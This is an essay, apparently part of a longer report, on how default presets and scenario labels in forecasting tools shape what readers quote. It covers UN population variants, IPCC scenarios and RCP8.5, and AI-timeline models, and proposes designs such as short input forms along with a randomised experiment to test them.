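The United Nations publishes low, medium and high variants of its population projections, and most people who cite a UN forecast mean the medium one. The UN encourages this by using the medium variant in its own headlines. This is reasonable because the medium variant is now based on the median of thousands of simulated futures for each country.

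The other two names are less helpful. In the 2022 edition, the figures for world population in 2100 were:

| | Billions of people |
|---|---|
| **Low variant** | 7.0 |
| **Bottom of the 95% range** | 8.9 |
| **Medium variant** | 10.4 |
| **Top of the 95% range** | 12.4 |
| **High variant** | 14.8 |

The low and high variants are both well outside the range the UN considered 95% likely. The high variant assumes that women in every country eventually have half a child more, on average, than in the medium variant. That is plausible for one country, but much less so for all of them at once. A reader who knows only the three names could easily think 14.8 billion is a moderately pessimistic forecast. *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a report by the US National Research Council, had already criticised such variants for not indicating how likely they were.

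### Climate scenarios without a central case

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tried to stop people from picking a central case. In 1992 it had published six emissions scenarios, and researchers commonly used one of them, IS92a, as the standard forecast. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) presented 40 scenarios based on four storylines about how the world might develop. The panel chose an even number of storylines partly so that none would look central, and it declined to say how likely any of the scenarios was.

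The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *What Is 'Dangerous' Climate Change?* (2001) that policymakers need to know how likely severe warming is, and that if the experts gave no probabilities, users would make up their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices, which can't be given probabilities the way repeatable physical events can. They thought invented probabilities would hide how little anyone knew.

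As Schneider had predicted, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the scenarios as equally likely that same year, although nobody who wrote the scenarios had called them that. On that assumption, they calculated a 90% range of 1.7°C to 4.9°C for warming between 1990 and 2100.

Publishing several scenarios in 2000 also didn't stop people from returning to a central case. Running a climate model takes a lot of computing time, so for the IPCC's 2007 report, modelling groups concentrated on three of the scenarios: one with low emissions, one with high emissions and one in between, called A1B. The IPCC then used A1B for many of its maps of regional climate change.

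### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

The next set had four pathways with technical names. In the highest, RCP8.5, greenhouse gases and other human influences add 8.5 watts of heating per square metre by 2100. Because the name is technical and doesn't indicate likelihood, many people writing for a wider audience called the pathway "business as usual" instead. This was understandable, since its developers had described it in 2011 as a fairly conservative business-as-usual case. But its emissions were higher than in about 90% of published scenarios without climate policy.

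Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised the "business as usual" label for RCP8.5 in *Emissions – the 'Business as Usual' Story Is Misleading* (2020). They wrote that the pathway required coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100, even though clean energy was getting cheaper. They estimated that policies already in place would lead to about 3°C of warming, compared with nearly 5°C under RCP8.5. They thought scientists could keep studying the pathway but should call it an unlikely worst case, and they asked scenario developers to give probabilities.

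Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied in *RCP8.5 Tracks Cumulative CO2 Emissions* (2020) that total emissions since 2005 had been within 1% of the pathway, which made it useful for planning up to mid-century. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match depended on land-use emissions, which are hard to measure, and that fossil fuel emissions were heading below the pathway. Past agreement is weak evidence in any case, because the pathways differ little in their early years and a lot by 2100. A stronger argument for studying RCP8.5, though not for calling it business as usual, is that warming could release more carbon from soils and permafrost than models project, so lower emissions could still lead to very high concentrations.

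In its 2021 report, the IPCC described the likelihood of such high emissions as low. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues have since designed the scenarios for CMIP7, the next generation of climate-model runs. They judged emissions as high as those in the old top scenario to be implausible and lowered the top of the range. The new set has seven scenarios, including High, Medium and Low. People will probably quote Medium as the forecast. That would at least be easier to defend than quoting RCP8.5, because Medium assumes that current policies roughly continue.

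### Do any of the remedies work?

Using an even number of presets has been tried the longest, and it has worked poorly. The IPCC's six scenarios of 1992, its four storylines of 2000 and Britain's six pathways all ended up with a central case. Two presets leave no middle option, but a reader can still pick a date between them. Someone who saw only 2027 and 2040 on the Full Takeoff Model's site might write "the early 2030s", a date that neither preset gave.

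Labelling each preset with a probability deals more directly with the problem Schneider described. The label should give the chance of a result at least as extreme as the preset's. Instead of "Aggressive", the button could read "2027: less than a 10% chance of being this early, according to Davidson's simulation". The makers would need to run a simulation or use their own judgement, and the label should make clear which they used.

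Some experimental evidence supports using numbers. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues tested how people in 24 countries interpreted terms such as "very likely". People tended to read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and adding the numerical range next to the words brought their interpretations closer to the intended meaning. The experiment tested sentences, so the result may not apply to buttons on an interactive model. The UN's experience also suggests that people will still quote only the middle figure when a range is published, although that figure will at least be a median.

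Loading a random preset for each visitor would prevent any one author from always having the advantage of coming first. Some American states do something similar with the order of names on ballots. Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai (2008) used California's random ordering to measure the effect, and found that major-party candidates in primaries gained one to three percentage points from being listed first. Random ordering shares out this advantage without removing it. Each visitor to a forecasting page would still see one preset first, and two reporters could open the page on the same day and quote different dates. Nobody appears to have tried random presets on a public forecasting tool.

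Drawing all the presets on one chart avoids that problem, because every visitor sees the same thing and no preset has to come first. Any screenshot also shows the disagreement. But readers can give too much weight to individual lines. In a 2017 study of hurricane maps, Lace Padilla and colleagues found that people expected more damage at a location when one of the possible storm tracks crossed it. Readers of a forecast chart might similarly focus on the line that reaches a milestone in a year they care about. They can also mistake three lines, each showing one person's median, for the full range of possibilities.

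The AI Futures Project does a version of this on its home page, which shows team members' probability distributions for the full automation of software engineering together. Readers can see each person's uncertainty as well as the differences between people. The Full Takeoff Model's website also had a side-by-side comparison of scenarios, but Epoch AI put it in the reports section, away from the playground.

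## Should a tool show no forecast until the user has entered values?

Someone who loads a preset still gets a forecast without thinking about any input. A tool could instead show no forecast until the visitor has entered some values. This is an example of active choice, in which people have no default and must decide before they can continue.

A forecasting page could require visitors to enter values before seeing a forecast in one of three ways. With a blank form, every parameter starts empty and the chart appears only when the visitor has filled them all in. On a guess-first page, the visitor estimates a value, then sees the authors' value and picks between the two. With a short form, the visitor enters a few influential inputs and the page fills in the rest. None of the four AI forecasting tools appears to have used any of these designs, so the evidence has to come from pensions, charts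 and surveys.

### Employees who had to decide

In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), Carroll, Choi and colleagues studied a large American financial company that had unintentionally used active choice. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join the pension plan. The company then replaced the form with a telephone line that employees had to call if they wanted to join.

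After three months, 69% of employees who had to return the form had joined the plan, compared with 41% of those hired a year later, who had to call to join. The gap fell to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half, as more of the later group joined. The company changed other features of the plan at the same time, but Carroll and colleagues think those changes made the plan more attractive, so the form's effect may have been larger than these gaps suggest.

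The deadline doesn't seem to have made people careless. On average, they chose savings rates close to those that similar employees under the telephone system took 30 months to reach. Their rates also had less unexplained variation, but that could mean they gave less thought to their own circumstances.

Only 5% of employees failed to return the form, but it came in a packet with legally required tax and employment papers, and the personnel department followed up with anyone who forgot. Visitors to a website can close the page without entering any values, and no one can follow up with them.

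Inviting people to think about a decision may do much less than requiring one. At another company, researchers sent a survey to 1,503 employees who had not joined the pension plan, asking how much they ought to be saving and when they planned to join. Over the next four months, 3.3% of those who answered joined, compared with 3.7% of those who did not answer. Only 123 people answered, so the 3.3% is just four people. Still, a line on a forecasting page that reads "you can change these numbers" is more like that survey than like the compulsory form.

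### Is a forecast the right kind of choice?

Carroll and colleagues find in their model that active choice works best when people need different things and tend to put off deciding. They prefer a default when most people need roughly the same thing and know little about it. They would therefore make employees choose how much to save but give them a default set of investments, since most people know more about their own budgets than about funds.

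Most parameters in a forecasting model are more like the funds. Few visitors know anything about the returns to chip research that the modellers don't. Personal circumstances also matter less, since a young single parent and a 60-year-old may need different savings rates, but the computation needed to automate every task is the same whoever is asking. If the aim were only to give each visitor an accurate forecast, an expert's default would usually be better than the visitor's own guess.

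The better argument for asking visitors to enter values first is that nobody can then reasonably report the result as the prediction of the model's makers. This is true even if the values are poor, but visitors have to stay long enough to enter them.

### Guessing before seeing the answer

In 2015, the New York Times published an interactive chart called "You Draw It". Readers drew a line showing how they thought the chance of going to college rose with parents' income, and the page then drew the real line next to theirs.

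In *Explaining the Gap*, Kim, Reinecke and Hullman (2017) tested whether people remember data better if they predict it before seeing it. They divided 378 people into nine groups and showed them how voters of different ethnicities and incomes had voted in two American states in 2008. Some participants first predicted part of the data. Some wrote an explanation of what they saw, or got feedback on how far off their prediction was. After a three-minute puzzle test, everyone tried to recall the figures.

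The table shows how much closer their answers were than those of people who had only looked at a chart. The last column comes from repeating the experiment with unfamiliar data on blood sugar in mice.

| What participants did | Voting data: reduction in error (percentage points) | Mouse data: reduction in error (units of blood sugar) |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted** | 2.3 | no clear effect |
| **Predicted and got feedback** | 3.5 | 1.3 |
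| **Predicted and explained the difference** | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| **Explained without predicting** | 3.5 | 1.8 |

Predicting helped with the voting data, but people who explained the chart without predicting did about as well. Predicting alone had no clear effect with unfamiliar data, which includes most model inputs. Predicting also made no difference when the researchers presented the data as text, or when the data were already familiar (calories in fast food). The benefits for understanding were smaller still. People who predicted and then got feedback or wrote an explanation remembered the trends in the voting data better, but not those in the other two sets.

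Guessing also distorted how people later remembered the true figures. For 76% of the values, their memory was wrong in the same direction as their guess. A visitor who guesses a doubling time of 8 months and then learns that Kokotajlo uses 5 might later remember it as 6.

In *Imagining Replications*, Hullman, Kay and colleagues (2017) had people draw the results they would expect if scientists repeated an experiment. This made them better at predicting the results of other repeated experiments. People also remembered the uncertainty better when they saw it as separate possible outcomes rather than as a smooth curve. A forecasting page could do this by showing 20 possible arrival dates as dots.

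These studies all had a correct answer to reveal, whereas a guess-first forecasting page can reveal only its authors' estimates. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger showed in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000) that people tend to give too little weight to other people's estimates once they have made their own. If the page authors' estimates are much better than the visitor's, asking for a guess first could leave the visitor with a worse forecast than showing a default would.

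### What a blank form would ask of people

GATE's documentation lists 35 parameters, not counting the optional add-ons, and one of them is the maximum possible efficiency of AI software compared with today's. Epoch AI calls this value highly speculative, sets the default at 10,000, and considers anything from 100 to a trillion plausible. If the tool left the field blank, most users would be guessing when they filled it in.

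Many visitors would leave before entering all the values. Suppose 5% of the remaining visitors give up at each question. A form with five questions would keep 77% of visitors, and one with 35 would keep 17%. Those who finished would be unusually patient or already interested in the subject, so their forecasts would be weak evidence of what visitors in general believe.

If the fields start empty, some users would look for a number to copy. Madrian and Shea's pension study contains a hint of this. After the company began enrolling new staff automatically, employees not covered by the change also moved their money toward the default fund. People can take a published value as advice even when it isn't filled in for them.

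The figure a visitor copies can change the forecast by years. In the three-input version of the AI Futures Model, a visitor has to enter how much AI speeds up software engineers today. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study with an estimate as low as 1.04 times and an Anthropic staff survey with an average of 4 times. With Kokotajlo's August values for the other two inputs, the model forecasts the Automated Coder in spring 2030 using the lower figure and in September 2027 using the higher one. METR thought its figure was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part, and Lifland and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's staff overestimate the benefit. A visitor who copied the first figure they found in a search would not know about either problem.

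### Sliders and wording still steer the answer

A designer who removes the default value can still influence what users enter, because a slider's handle has to start somewhere unless the page hides it. Mingnan Liu and Frederick Conrad, in *Where Should I Start?* (2019), varied the starting point in four web surveys. On scales with 101 points, more people answered 25, 50, 75 or 100 when the handle started at that value. Hiding the handle until people clicked avoided this, but more people then skipped the question on these scales.

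The ends of the scale also affect people's answers. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, in *Response Scales* (1985), asked Germans how much television they watched each day. When the options ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", 16% said they watched more than two and a half hours. When the options ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half", 38% did. People seem to have assumed that the middle of the scale was normal.

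Starting every slider in the middle would not be neutral either, because the middle depends on the scale. GATE's limit on software efficiency ranges from 100 to a trillion, so its midpoint is about 500 billion on a linear scale and 10 million on a logarithmic one. Epoch AI's default is a fifth of the way along the logarithmic scale.

A box where people type a number avoids these problems, but the wording of the question can still change the answer. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. For each milestone, some researchers were given dates and estimated how likely the milestone was by each one. Others were given probabilities, such as 50%, and estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach each one. Both questions measure the same belief, so similar groups should give similar forecasts, but the researchers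 who had to give probabilities tended to forecast later dates.

The description of the milestone mattered even more. Researchers asked when unaided machines would be better and cheaper than people at every task gave a median of 2047. A different group of them, asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, gave a median of 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later.

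If specialists' answers about their own field can shift this much, so can visitors' answers about a model's inputs. A page could ask for either a doubling time in months or growth per year. A doubling time of 5 months is the same as 5.3-fold growth per year, but few people would recognise that, so the two questions could easily lead to different forecasts. Showing both figures as the visitor types would at least let people notice when they don't believe what they have entered.

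### A short form for the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model would suit a short form because its developers have already chosen the five most influential inputs for the main sliders. The page could leave those five blank, fill in the others, and show the visitor's date next to each author's once the visitor has entered values. The August change of method may have changed which five inputs are most influential.

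A short form would help less for GATE. Epoch AI names four parameters as the most important, but says it has only weak evidence for its own value for one of them, the "FLOP gap fraction". This is the share of the remaining increase in training computation, counted in factors of ten, that separates 20% automation from full automation.

The three-input version of the AI Futures Model shows what a visitor might learn from the comparison. Suppose someone enters an uplift of 1.5 today, a doubling time of 6 months and an uplift of 25 for the Automated Coder. The formula gives a wait of about 33 months from August 2026, so the milestone arrives in mid-2029. Kokotajlo's inputs, 2, 5 and 20, gave May 2028. The page could then swap in Kokotajlo's values one at a time:

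| Value taken from Kokotajlo | Change in the visitor's date |
|---|---|
| **Uplift today** | 6 months earlier |
| **Doubling time** | 5.6 months earlier |
| **Uplift at the milestone** | 2 months earlier |

The largest part of this disagreement is about how useful AI already is to programmers, a question that better studies could settle. A visitor who saw only the two dates would probably assume the dispute was about the future.

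The developers would still have to decide whose values to use for the inputs they don't ask about. One user of the site, apparently starting from Lifland's settings, switched the trend in time horizons to a plain exponential and got an Automated Coder in 2042, eight years later than Kokotajlo got with the same switch. Hidden inputs could account for some of that difference, though some may also come from inputs that a short form would ask for. The safest approach is to run the visitor's answers once with each author's remaining values and show all the dates, with labels such as "your five inputs, Lifland's for the rest".

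The page should also ask visitors when they expect the milestone before it shows them a result. With superforecasters' inputs, the Direct Approach model gave a far higher chance of transformative AI than the superforecasters themselves did. If a visitor expects an Automated Coder in 2040 and the model returns 2029, the page can show both dates and suggest that the visitor may not really believe one of the inputs, or may believe something the equations leave out.

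This design would remove the single opening date that seems to be nobody's forecast. Every line on the chart would have a name, and a reporter who wanted the group's view could quote the authors' lines without entering their own values. The page should let people skip the questions and go straight to the authors' forecasts. Otherwise a reporter in a hurry might enter arbitrary numbers and quote the result.

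Requiring values first would not stop tuned runs. A person who wanted an early date could enter five favourable values, and would know exactly which inputs to use from the form. The page could make this a little harder by keeping a visitor's first result and marking later ones as revised, although anyone could reload the page and start again. Lifland and colleagues tried to follow a similar rule in August by not looking at the results while they chose their parameters. In one exception they disclose, Lifland saw the simplified model's output before setting the uplift inputs.

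A short form also would not make people more sceptical of the model's structure, and it might make them less so. In *The IKEA Effect* (2012), Michael Norton and colleagues found that people would pay more for a storage box they had assembled themselves than for an identical ready-made one. Visitors who have worked out five inputs may trust the resulting date more than they should, even though all the equations and most of the numbers came from someone else.

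### How to test the designs

A randomised experiment could compare the options fairly cheaply. Each participant would see one version of the same model:

| Group | What the participant sees |
|---|---|
| **Kokotajlo's defaults** | The usual page, opening with Kokotajlo's values |
| **Lifland's defaults** | The same page, opening with Lifland's values |
| **Authors together** | Every author's forecast on one chart, with no questions |
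| **Guess-first** | A question about each main input, then the authors' values |
| **Short form** | Five blank inputs, then the participant's date beside the authors' |
| **Blank form** | Every input blank |

The "authors together" group is important because the short form both asks for values and displays several named forecasts. If the chart alone prevented mistakes just as well, there would be no reason to make anyone answer questions.

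The main outcome should be the headline and one sentence that participants write about what the page predicts, after spending a few minutes on it. Raters who didn't know which version each person had seen would check whether the sentence credited the right person and kept the conditions. Journalists would be the best participants, though students who write for campus newspapers would be easier to recruit. The experiment would need about 390 people in each group, or roughly 2,300 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in errors from 50% to 40%.

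Comparing the two groups with defaults would also show how strongly an opening value pulls people's own estimates. Suppose one page opens with a doubling time of 5 months and the other with 7, and participants' own final estimates average 5.6 and 6.4. The estimates differ by 0.8 months, which is 40% of the 2-month difference between the defaults. A week later, the researchers could ask participants to recall each author's date and their own, to see whether guessing first makes people confuse the two. They could also ask how likely participants think the model is to be right, to see whether entering values makes them overconfident in it.

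Paid participants will finish almost any form, so this experiment could not show how many ordinary visitors would leave. The AI Futures Project could measure that on its own site by giving a random half of visitors the short form for a few weeks and counting how many reach a forecast. The comparison should include everyone who opened the page, even those who left at the first question. If the researchers compared only people who finished, the longest form might look best only because it had driven away everyone likely to misread the result.
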